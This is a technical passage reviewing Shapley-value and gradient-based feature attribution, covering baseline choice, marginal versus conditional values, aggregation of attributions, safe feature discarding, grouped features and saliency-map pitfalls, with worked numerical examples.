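Marginal values have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. In the example with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), the marginal calculation used f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), although x1 and x2 are equal in every row. The training data provide no information about what the output should be for those two inputs.

A second model, 10 + 9·x1, makes the same predictions as the small model for both rows, 10 and 19, but its marginal attributions at (1, 1) are 4.5 and 0 instead of 2 and 2.5. The conditional attributions are 2.25 and 2.25 for both models. The marginal values correctly show someone auditing the software that the formulas differ, but the difference in attributions is arbitrary for someone studying the data, because the formulas make the same predictions for every observation.

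*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example in which unrealistic inputs change the top-ranked feature. A model rejects a 35-year-old loan applicant, and the data include both age and a life stage (young, middle or older) that depends entirely on age. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, fills in absent features from other applicants. One is 63, which produces a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Kernel SHAP ranks life stage first, with an attribution of about 0.23. The paper's method, also called RelShap, enforces the link between the two columns whenever age is known, so life stage gets 0 and age ranks first. Lee and colleagues computed both sets of values exactly, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

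The Kernel SHAP result, which they call an artefact, shows that the model uses life stage in some way, because a marginal value can be nonzero only if the model's output responds to that column. RelShap gives 0 because life stage is redundant once age is known. A developer deciding whether to remove the life stage column would want to know both.

Conditional values avoid impossible combinations only if the analyst can estimate the conditional averages well. To estimate them, researchers have assumed that the data follow a normal distribution, weighted rows by their similarity to the sample, or trained neural networks to generate the missing features. Lee and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates carry over directly into the attributions.

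### True to the model or true to the data

Some critics saw the two rival definitions as a fundamental problem for Shapley values. Chen and colleagues replied that each suits a different purpose, since marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data".

Conditional Shapley values spread credit between correlated features. An example is the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the sample (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are both 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal values stay the same, but the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional values of x2 and x3 both approach 2.5.

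Chen and colleagues first tested this in practice on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, using a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal or conditional Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The formula for linear models largely guarantees this result, since setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its marginal value. Still, the test shows that an applicant who relies on conditional values can end up changing features that make little or no difference to the decision.

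The other test concerned biology, where researchers care more about genes than about any one model. Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a lasso to predict it. A lasso tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values gave some of the credit to the dropped genes, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values. Marginal values also spread the credit and reflected the correlations better when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that divides weight among correlated features.

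The two sides also disagree about what it means for fairness that conditional values can credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out BMI. Conditional values still credited BMI because it correlates with model inputs such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through substitutes, though they concede that a simple correlation analysis could do the same. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature its developers had deliberately excluded. An auditor can avoid that mistake by checking the model's inputs, which the conditional values alone don't reveal.

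Chen and colleagues conclude that most applications need an explanation of the model itself, and therefore marginal values. That seems a sensible default, as long as users remember that some of the inputs used to compute those values may be impossible.

### Choosing a baseline for tables and text

For tables, the simplest single baselines are zero, the mean and the median. Zero works well if it means absence, as with a count of missed payments, but a blood pressure of 0 is impossible. In standardised columns, zero is the mean. The mean of a yes/no column might be 0.3, which no row contains, whereas the median is normally a value that occurs in the data. A baseline that combines each column's mean or median may still describe a case that doesn't exist. For images, people often use a black, blurred or average image. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, also requires a choice of baseline.

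Words have no natural zero, so one option is to replace an absent word with a mask token, a placeholder that some language models were trained to fill in. Other models may not have been trained with it, and even one that was may behave oddly when most of a sentence is masked. Deleting the word avoids placeholders but shortens the text and can change its grammar or meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not profitable" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning.

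A third option is to write a neutral version of the text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, did this for FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT scored "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" at about 0.94 and their baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", at about −0.04.

| Phrase in the sample | Replacement in the baseline | Attribution |
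|---|---|---|
| strong | nothing | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

The attributions sum to 0.98, the gap between the two scores. The opening words get 0 because they are the same in both texts. Chen and Guo also prove that a word can't get a negative attribution if using it instead of its replacement never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the text. The result for "strong" is easy to interpret because the model's score for the baseline is almost neutral. If "weak" had replaced "strong" in the baseline, the attribution would measure the difference between good and bad news.

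### Backgrounds with average predictions

A baseline made of average feature values doesn't generally produce the average prediction. For the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), the mean input is (0.5, 0.5). The small model predicts 13.5 there, but its average prediction over the two rows is 14.5. Attributions from the mean input therefore account for a gap of 5.5, although the sample's prediction is only 4.5 above the average.

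*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes a background set of real rows whose predictions are close to the average. The procedure starts with a fixed number of rows whose predictions are nearest the average, then adjusts the selection to bring its mean prediction as close to the average as possible. Existing SHAP software can use the result without modification. Because the selection isn't random, it also removes the variation that comes from sampling a background set.

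In a test on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, Hentschel measured how far the model's average output on each background was from its average over the data. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for 100 images chosen by the new procedure.

Using the full data set as background already makes the average prediction the baseline, so the proposal changes only how the gap between a prediction and that baseline is divided among the features. Hentschel illustrates this with the model (x1 − 1)² + x2, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the mean input is 1. Rows with predictions near 2 have an average x2 of about 0.56. A sample with x2 = 0, the population average, therefore gets an attribution of about −0.56 for x2, instead of the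 0 it would get with the full data set as background.

Hentschel argues that this reveals structure that averaging over the full data set hides. It also means that an ordinary feature value can appear to lower the prediction, which would confuse a reader who assumed the comparison was with the whole population. As Hentschel acknowledges, the proposal doesn't prevent unrealistic inputs, because the calculation still mixes the sample's features with those of other rows.

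### Two baselines with similar faithfulness

Researchers sometimes judge attributions by their faithfulness, meaning how well they predict the output after some features are replaced. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, found that such a test may be of little help in choosing a baseline. They explained neural networks that predict physical processes, with small regions of the input as the features. One baseline set absent regions to zero, and the other set them to the sample's mean.

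To measure faithfulness, Stiller and colleagues replaced random sets of regions and compared the resulting outputs with the sums of the attributions for the remaining regions. A score of 1 means a perfect match. With 1,024 regions, their method's median score in a model of fluid flow through porous material was 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the mean baseline. In a model of diffusion, the medians were 0.994 with zero and 0.915 with the mean. They concluded that the baseline made no meaningful difference to faithfulness. Yet when they computed accurate reference attributions with each baseline, the median correlation between the two maps was −0.24 for the flow model and −0.02 for the diffusion model.

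Both baselines can score well because the test replaces regions with the same baseline that produced the attributions. Each set of attributions therefore gives a good account of what happens when regions are replaced with its own baseline. In the flow model, the input is the material's permeability, so setting a region to zero makes it impermeable. The attributions then concentrate around the point whose prediction is being explained, where a blocked region would cut off the flow. With the mean as the baseline, fluid can pass through every region, and the attributions spread across the whole field.

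Stiller and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline alongside the attributions, and using a mean as the baseline where zero is physically impossible. But if the mean is computed separately for each sample, each sample has its own zero point, which makes attributions harder to compare between samples.

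## Comparing and averaging attributions across samples

Subtracting one sample's attributions from another's makes sense only if both start from the same zero point. Suppose samples A and B share the baseline b. Efficiency gives one equation for each sample:

f(A) − f(b) = Σ φi(A)

f(B) − f(b) = Σ φi(B)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes f(b):

f(A) − f(B) = Σ [φi(A) − φi(B)]

The differences in attribution therefore sum to the difference between the two predictions. The same is true of marginal and conditional Shapley values if they are computed with the same data for both samples, because the average prediction then replaces the baseline prediction f(b).

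If A has the baseline b and B has a different baseline c, the baseline predictions no longer cancel, and the equation needs a correction:

f(A) − f(B) = Σ [φi(A) − φi(B)] + f(b) − f(c)

The small model f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2 shows both cases.

| Sample | Prediction | Baseline | Baseline prediction | Attributions of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 19 | (0, 0) | 10 | 4, 5 |
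| B = (1, 0) | 12 | (0, 0) | 10 | 2, 0 |
| B = (1, 0) | 12 | (0, 1) | 13 | 4, −5 |

With the shared baseline, the differences are 2 and 5, which sum to 7, the gap between 19 and 12. If B is measured from (0, 1) instead, the differences are 0 and 10. Their sum is 3 too high, and adding the correction, 10 − 13 = −3, brings it back to 7.

The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which feature the 3 points belong to. Choosing two baselines with the same prediction doesn't solve this either. The input (−0.5, 1) also has a prediction of 10, and with it as the baseline, B's attributions are 6 and −4. Subtracting these from A's gives −2 and 9, which sum to 7, instead of 2 and 5. A bank would run into both problems if it explained each applicant against the average for their own branch and then compared applicants from different branches.

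### The same value with different credit

Even with a shared baseline, a feature's attribution can differ between two samples because another feature differs. In the example, x1 is 1 in both samples, but its attribution is 4 in A and 2 in B. The interaction between x1 and x2 adds 4 to the prediction for A, and x1 gets half of that. In B, x2 is 0, so the interaction adds nothing.

Using B as the baseline for A compares them directly and gives the attributions (0, 7) from the previous section. Subtraction gives (2, 5), which has the same total. The direct comparison shows which differences between A and B produced the gap in their predictions, while subtraction shows how each feature's credit relative to (0, 0) changed. The two methods agree if the model has no interactions, because each attribution then depends only on the feature's own value.

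Attributions from direct comparisons don't add up across steps. Going from (0, 0) to B gives 2 and 0, and going from B to A gives 0 and 7. These add up to 2 and 7, but going straight from (0, 0) to A gives 4 and 5. Directly comparing every pair of 1,000 samples would also take 499,500 calculations, while a common baseline needs only 1,000.

The direct approach usually suits a single before-and-after comparison. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain changes in business statistics. In its example, the success rate of an online service falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, although it rises at both data centres. The first centre goes from 40 to 45 successes in 50 requests. The second goes from 10 successes in 20 requests to 55 in 100, so the centre with the lower rate now handles most of the traffic. Applying the Shapley formula to these counts gives the second centre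 −10.0 percentage points and the first +5.2, which sum to the overall change of −4.8.

### Averages that keep their signs

Averaging the efficiency equation over a group of samples shows that the mean signed attributions sum to the group's mean prediction minus the baseline prediction. Two groups with the same baseline can therefore be compared in the same way as two samples.

For example, suppose one group contains the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the other contains (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The mean attributions to x1 and x2 are 3 and 2.5 in the first group, and 0 and 1.5 in the second. The differences are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, the difference between the mean predictions of 15.5 and 11.5. x2 gets 1 of the 4 points because of the interaction, even though half the inputs in each group have x2 = 1.

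For marginal Shapley values, the signed mean over the entire background set is zero for every feature. The proof starts with a single baseline. Write φi(x; r) for the attribution of feature i when x is the sample and r is the baseline. Swapping their roles reverses the sign:

φi(r; x) = −φi(x; r)

This is because switching the features one at a time from r's values to x's takes the model through a series of inputs. Switching them back in the reverse order takes it through the same inputs backwards, so each change in the prediction keeps its size and reverses its sign. Every order has a reverse, so the average over all orders changes sign too.

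The marginal value for x is the average of φi(x; r) over the m background rows, a result that Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, derive from the regression that SHAP software uses. Averaging over the samples as well gives

(1/m²) · Σ over x, Σ over r of φi(x; r)

with x and r both running over the same rows. Each pair of different rows appears twice, once in each role, and the two terms cancel. The terms with x = r are zero, so the whole sum is zero.

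For instance, if the background rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the small model's marginal values are 2 and 2.5 at (1, 1) and −2 and −2.5 at (0, 0), so each feature's values average to zero. Conditional values also average to zero over the data, because the average of v(S) is the mean prediction for every feature set S.

Signed means therefore can't be used to rank features over the whole background set, but they are still useful for subgroups. If a feature averages +3 in one half of the rows, it must average −3 in the other half. The result doesn't apply to samples from a different population or to a fixed baseline such as (0, 0).

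### Averages that drop their signs

Mean absolute SHAP avoids this cancellation, but its values generally don't add up to the average difference between the model's prediction and its baseline output. The samples (1, 1) and (−1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0), show how the two averages differ.

| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions at (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Attributions at (−1, 1) | −4 | 1 | −3 |
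| Signed mean | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The signed mean attributions sum to the mean prediction gap, 3. The mean absolute attributions sum to 7, which matches neither the mean gap nor the mean absolute gap, 6. x2 ranks first by signed mean, but x1 ranks first by mean absolute value.

Squaring attributions, like taking their absolute values, prevents positive and negative values from cancelling when they are averaged. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for inferring causal networks, averages the squared SHAP values and takes the square root. For a linear model with independent features, all scaled to a variance of 1, the result is the absolute value of each feature's coefficient.

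The choice between mean absolute value and root mean square can matter for rare features. Suppose a linear model has two independent yes/no features. One applies to 1% of people and changes the prediction by 10, while the other applies to half of them and changes it by 1. The mean absolute attributions are about 0.2 and 0.5, so the common feature ranks first, but the root mean squares are about 1.0 and 0.5, which puts the rare feature first. Both rankings are valid, but a reader looking for features that strongly affect the predictions for a few people could miss one in a chart of mean absolute values.

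Effects can also cancel within a single attribution, before its absolute value is taken. At (1, −1), x1 adds 2 to the small model's prediction on its own, but its half of the interaction is −2, so its attribution is 0. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests either reporting interactions separately or taking the absolute value of each part before adding them, which would give x1 a score of 4 here.

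Published charts rarely include any of this detail. *φ-Table* points out that the usual ranking has no statistical summary of direction, uncertainty or stability.

### Zero SHAP values for a feature that matters

Analysts often drop the features with the smallest mean absolute SHAP values, usually by ranking the features and choosing a threshold. *MinShap* (2026) says this method generally has no formal statistical guarantees.

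A zero attribution for one sample does not justify dropping a feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of cos(2π·x1) + sin(2π·x2), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The attribution of x1 is cos(2π·x1), which is zero at x1 = 0.25 but not at most other values. The paper recommends checking whether the attribution varies across all inputs.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that even checking SHAP values on all the data may not show whether a feature is safe to discard. They call a feature safe to discard over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature get the same prediction. They constructed a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. The marginal SHAP value of one feature is zero everywhere on the ring, yet the prediction depends on that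 feature.

The failure occurs because marginal values use unrealistic inputs, and the model's output at points off the ring can offset its behaviour on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program. They divided the plane into a grid, required the feature's SHAP values to be zero in the cells with data, and maximised the difference between two predictions that should be equal if the feature doesn't matter.

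Four data points arranged in a ring are enough to reproduce the effect by hand. The table gives a model's predictions for nine inputs. Only the four marked inputs occur in the data, each equally often.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 2 | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |
| x2 = 1 | −1 (data) | 0 | 1 (data) |
| x2 = 0 | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |

On the data, the prediction is always x1 − 1, so x2 adds no information once x1 is known. The prediction for the sample (2, 1) is 1, and the average prediction over the data is 0. When only x1 is known, x2 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the background rows, and the predictions are −3, 1, 1 and −3, which average −1. When only x2 is known, the average is 0. The attribution of x1 is therefore ½[(−1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0, and the attribution of x2 is 1, the entire difference between the prediction and the average.

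At the other data points, x1 also gets 0 and x2 gets whatever gap there is. An analyst who dropped x1 and kept x2 would be left with a feature that can't distinguish a prediction of −1 from one of 1.

### The extended support and column shuffling

The remedy is to check the attributions at more inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of inputs obtained by varying each feature independently over its range in the data. In the example, this is the full grid of nine inputs. Their main theorem is that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature can be discarded there. The attribution of x1 is 2 or −2 at each of the grid's four corners, so the model uses x1.

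The full proof uses Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that deals with families of transformations, but the two-feature case is short. Let g1(x1) be the average prediction when only x1 is known, g2(x2) the average when only x2 is known, and μ the overall average. If the attribution of x1 is zero everywhere, the Shapley formula gives

f(x1, x2) + g1(x1) = g2(x2) + μ

Averaging both sides over x2 turns f(x1, x2) into g1(x1), so the left side becomes 2·g1(x1) and the right side becomes a constant. Therefore g1 is constant, and f depends only on x2. The averaging step uses every combination of x1 and x2, so zeros on the data alone aren't sufficient.

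SHAP values are rarely exactly zero in practice, so a second theorem covers small ones. It applies to a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, when both the samples and the background come from the extended distribution, in which the features are independent. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d²·ε over that distribution.

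Analysts can approximate the extended distribution by shuffling each column of the data separately. They then run Kernel SHAP on the shuffled rows and average the absolute values as usual, without changing the software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a similar bound for this procedure, with an extra term for Kernel SHAP's sampling error. Their proof deals with Kernel SHAP's output directly, so the bound holds even if that output poorly approximates the true Shapley values.

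The bound is loose when there are many features. For outputs between 0 and 1, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. With 100 features, the theorem improves on that only if the mean absolute SHAP value is below 0.000025. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so the error on real data could be larger if real rows make up a small part of the extended distribution.

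A large value after shuffling doesn't prove that a feature is necessary, either. If two columns are identical, a model that uses both could do without one on real data, but shuffling makes the columns differ, so both may get high scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for removing features, and that they aim to make an already common practice safe. Shuffling is also a poor choice for explaining individual predictions, because it can change the baseline prediction, as it did in the previous section.

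### Attributing performance instead of predictions

A feature can strongly influence predictions and still make them worse. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't show this because it doesn't use the true labels.

One way to include the true labels is to explain the probability that a classifier gives to each sample's true class. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) shows that the signed means of these attributions sum to a measure of the model's accuracy, minus the accuracy it would have without using any features. If there are two balanced classes and the model gives the true class an average probability of 80%, the signed means sum to 30 percentage points. They don't cancel to zero because the explained output changes with the sample's true class.

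Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) developed this idea into SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Its value function measures how much knowing the features in S reduces the model's average error, compared with always predicting the average. SAGE values therefore sum to the model's total improvement over that prediction. By linearity, they are also the signed means of SHAP values computed for each sample's error.

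Suppose the correct answer is x1, but the model predicts x1 + x2. The features are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The SHAP values of the prediction are x1 and x2, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP of 1, even though x1 reduces the model's mean squared error and x2 increases it.

| Known features | Model's prediction | Mean squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
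| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 |

The SAGE values are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. They sum to 0 because the complete model is no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0.

Covert and colleagues used this property to find faulty data. When they shifted the month column by one in a set of bank marketing records, the column's SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. They also retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and compared each model's performance with the total importance of its features. For SAGE, the correlation ranged from 0.49 on images of handwritten digits to 0.99 on the bank records. On all five data sets, it was the highest or close to the highest among the methods tested. Those methods did not include mean absolute SHAP, which they call a heuristic, so the test doesn't show how much better SAGE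 is than mean absolute SHAP.

SAGE values also depend on the choice of value function. Covert and colleagues define them with conditional averages, but their software uses marginal averages because they are easier to compute. In the four-point ring, if the model's predictions are all correct, the conditional SAGE values are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, which is the right division. The marginal values are −0.5 and 1, so a user of the software would conclude that x1 harms the model's performance and that x2 is responsible for all of its success.

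### Adding up groups of features

Related features, such as the details of a borrower's payment history, are often easier to understand as a group. An analyst can add up their Shapley values or recalculate with the group as one player, and the two results can differ.

In the earlier example of the product x1·x2·x3, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x1 and x2 together have 2/3. If x1 and x2 form a single player, the output is 1 only when both that player and x3 are present, so each of the two players gets 1/2.

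Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) explain the difference in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*. Grouping still splits each interaction equally, but among groups instead of single features. When two features in different groups interact, both methods give each side half of the interaction. The methods differ only when three or more features interact, so the small two-feature model can't show a difference.

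In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) studied the same question with conditional Shapley values. They proved that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. In simulations with linear models, the results diverged as the correlation between groups increased. They also reported large differences for a model with independent features and nonlinear pairwise interactions. Pairwise interactions can't cause a difference when the features are independent, so estimation error is a more likely explanation, as each average used 1,000 random draws.

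Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up the separate values, which also takes much longer. Combining 50 features into five groups reduces the work by a factor of more than 10¹³. When software has split one category, such as type of car, into several yes/no columns, they recommend treating those columns as a single player. This also avoids inputs in which a car has two types or none.

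One advantage of adding up separate values is that a group's total doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the other features. In a product of four features, x1 and x2 as a single player get 1/3 if x3 and x4 are separate players, but 1/2 if x3 and x4 are also combined. The separate values of x1 and x2 add up to 1/2 in either case.

### Video frames, questions and answers

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, compared groups of very different inputs. They tested six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, using 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets. The players were individual video frames and individual words or numbers in the question and answer options. They removed a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with a space. They estimated Shapley values for the logit of the correct answer.

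They summarised these values in two ways. The modality contribution is a group's share of the total absolute attribution, where the groups are the video, the question and the answer options. The per-feature contribution first takes the average absolute value within each group, so that a long video doesn't score highly just because it has many frames.

On EgoSchema, a data set of first-person videos, a model called VideoLLaMA3 had the following scores.

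| Measure | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality contribution | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Per-feature contribution | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The video matters about twice as much as the question by the first measure and about a third as much by the second. VideoLLaMA3 used up to 180 frames, many of which can be nearly identical. If similar frames share the credit for the same information, sampling more frames lowers the average attribution per frame even if the model relies on the video just as much. Pollard and Wray's conclusion that models undervalue frames compared with words therefore depends partly on how finely they divided the video.

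Neither measure keeps the signs, so neither shows what a group does as a whole. For LLaVA-Video, another of the models, the video and the question each had a modality contribution of 0.15 on EgoSchema. Yet removing the whole video lowered accuracy from 72% to 46%, while removing the question raised it to 76%. Many small attributions can add up to a large effect if they have the same sign, or cancel out if they don't, and their absolute sum is the same in both cases. Adding the signed values would have preserved the link to the logit. Treating the video, the question and the answer options as three players would also have preserved it, with only eight combinations to evaluate for each question.

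The removal tests still support Pollard and Wray's broader point that the models rely heavily on the answer options. Removing the options reduced LLaVA-Video's accuracy on EgoSchema by 58 points, to below the 20% expected from guessing. When Pollard and Wray added wrong options taken from other questions, the per-feature contributions of the video and the question rose. With ten extra options, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points, compared with 26 without them. On LVBench, a data set of very long videos, the drop shrank from 20 points to 15, so a higher per-feature contribution for the video didn't always mean the model's accuracy depended on it more.

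## Gradient saliency: units, zero points and the missing reference

Users can subtract and average Shapley values when the samples share a baseline, but gradients have no baseline. For the model f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2, the slopes at (1, 1) are 6 for x1 and 7 for x2. They sum to 13, but the prediction rises by 9 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

These numbers describe small changes. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the prediction by 0.06, and raising both features by 0.01 raises it by about 0.13. The slope is the right number for the effect of a small change, and gradients can measure that effect better than Shapley values.

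### Gradient times input

Slopes are commonly turned into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain that people who debug linear models look at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a deep network. In a linear model, these products sum exactly to the prediction minus the output when every feature is zero.

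They generally don't if the model has interactions. Both features equal 1 in the example, so gradient times input also gives 6 and 7, which counts the interaction twice.

Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero and assumes that the slopes at the sample hold all the way to that baseline. For the small model, this assumption gives a prediction of 19 − 13 = 6 at (0, 0), but the actual prediction is 10. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, relate the method to Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a chosen point. They criticise methods that use gradients directly for their large errors and lack of a clearly defined baseline.

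Gradient times input sums to the output if a network consists only of weights and ReLUs, with no constant terms. The ReLU function, which many networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and the slopes are the same all the way from zero to the sample. Most networks do have constant terms, however.

### Features that matter but have no slope

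A feature can be responsible for the whole prediction and still have a gradient of zero, which is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The output is 1 higher at x = 2 than at x = 0, and x is the only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is zero too.

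Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution methods should satisfy a condition they call sensitivity, which gradients fail. If a sample and a baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

Saturation is a particular problem for probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability p is the slope of the logit multiplied by p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. The same logit slope therefore produces a probability slope about 250 times smaller at 99.9% than at 50%, even if the feature in question is what made the model so certain.

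### Changing the units and the zero point

Gradients and gradient times input also respond differently to changes in how a feature is recorded. Suppose someone measures x1 in a unit ten times larger, so the sample's value becomes 0.1. A step of one new unit is ten old units, so the gradient of x1 rises from 6 to 60. It was smaller than the gradient of x2 and is now far larger, although the model's predictions are the same. Gradient times input is still 60 × 0.1 = 6.

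Now suppose the unit stays the same but the zero point moves, so that every value of x1 is 5 higher. The sample's value becomes 6. The gradient is still 6, because a step of one unit has the same effect as before, but gradient times input rises to 6 × 6 = 36.

| Scale used for x1 | Gradients of x1, x2 | Gradient times input | Baseline Shapley, baseline converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |
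| Unit ten times larger | 60, 7 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |
| 5 added to every value | 6, 7 | 36, 7 | 4, 5 |

The baseline Shapley values in the last column don't change because the baseline changes scale along with the sample. On the shifted scale, the original baseline (0, 0) becomes (5, 0). If the analyst kept (0, 0) instead, the baseline would represent an original x1 of −5, and the attributions would be 24 and −5.

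This is the affine scale invariance that Sundararajan and Najmi ask for. If T multiplies a feature by a nonzero constant and adds another constant, the attributions for the model f with sample x and baseline b must equal those for the converted model with sample T(x) and baseline T(b). The converted model undoes T and then applies f. Conditional Shapley values also satisfy this condition.

### Shifted pixels in handwritten digits

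Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested a change of zero point on neural networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. They kept the first network's weights and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks gave the same output for every image and were 98.3% accurate.

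They also tried adding a checkerboard pattern to every image, with the constants adjusted in the same way.

| Method | 1 subtracted from every pixel | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |

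Raw gradients did not change when Kindermans and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, though the paper's title makes this easy to miss. Two related methods, Guided Backprop and PatternNet, were also unaffected. The gradient depends on the weights, which were the same in both networks, and the shift cancels out. Multiplying the gradient by the input brings the shift back in. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat to design a shift to make gradient times input produce a heat map of their choosing.

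The results for integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes between a baseline and the sample, depend on whether the baseline moved with the data. In the second network, an input of zeros is a white image, so the two maps used different references for the same digit. The black baseline used the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 with the rest of the data. When a checkerboard was added, a uniform image no longer matched the original black one, but black plus the checkerboard would have. With that baseline, integrated gradients would have produced the same map, because the method satisfies affine scale invariance. The experiment is therefore evidence against fixed rules for choosing baselines more than against integrated gradients.

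Raw gradients depend on the units of the inputs. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every gradient by 255. This doesn't affect the ranking of pixels within an image, because they all have the same unit, so it is less of a problem for saliency maps than for gradients on a table of incomes, ages and debts.

### Why saliency maps are hard to compare

Software often takes the absolute values of the slopes and then rescales them within each image so that the largest is 1. If the steepest slope is 20 in one image and 0.02 in another, both appear equally bright. Taking absolute values also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

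A practical reason for dropping the signs is that gradient methods consistently depend on absolute values for good results, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). The paper also reports that their performance fluctuated a lot depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities.

Keeping the signs and the original scale doesn't make gradients comparable, though. The previous section compared the samples A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), whose predictions are 19 and 12.

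| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at A | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Gradient at B | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Difference | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The samples differ only in x2, but the gradient with respect to x2 is the same in both. The gradient with respect to x1 differs by 4 because the interaction makes the model more responsive to x1 when x2 is 1. That difference correctly describes the model, but it doesn't explain why one prediction is 7 higher than the other.

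### Logit gradients can change when the probabilities don't

Gradient saliency has a further problem in classifiers with several classes. The softmax function computes the probabilities from only the differences between logits. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g.

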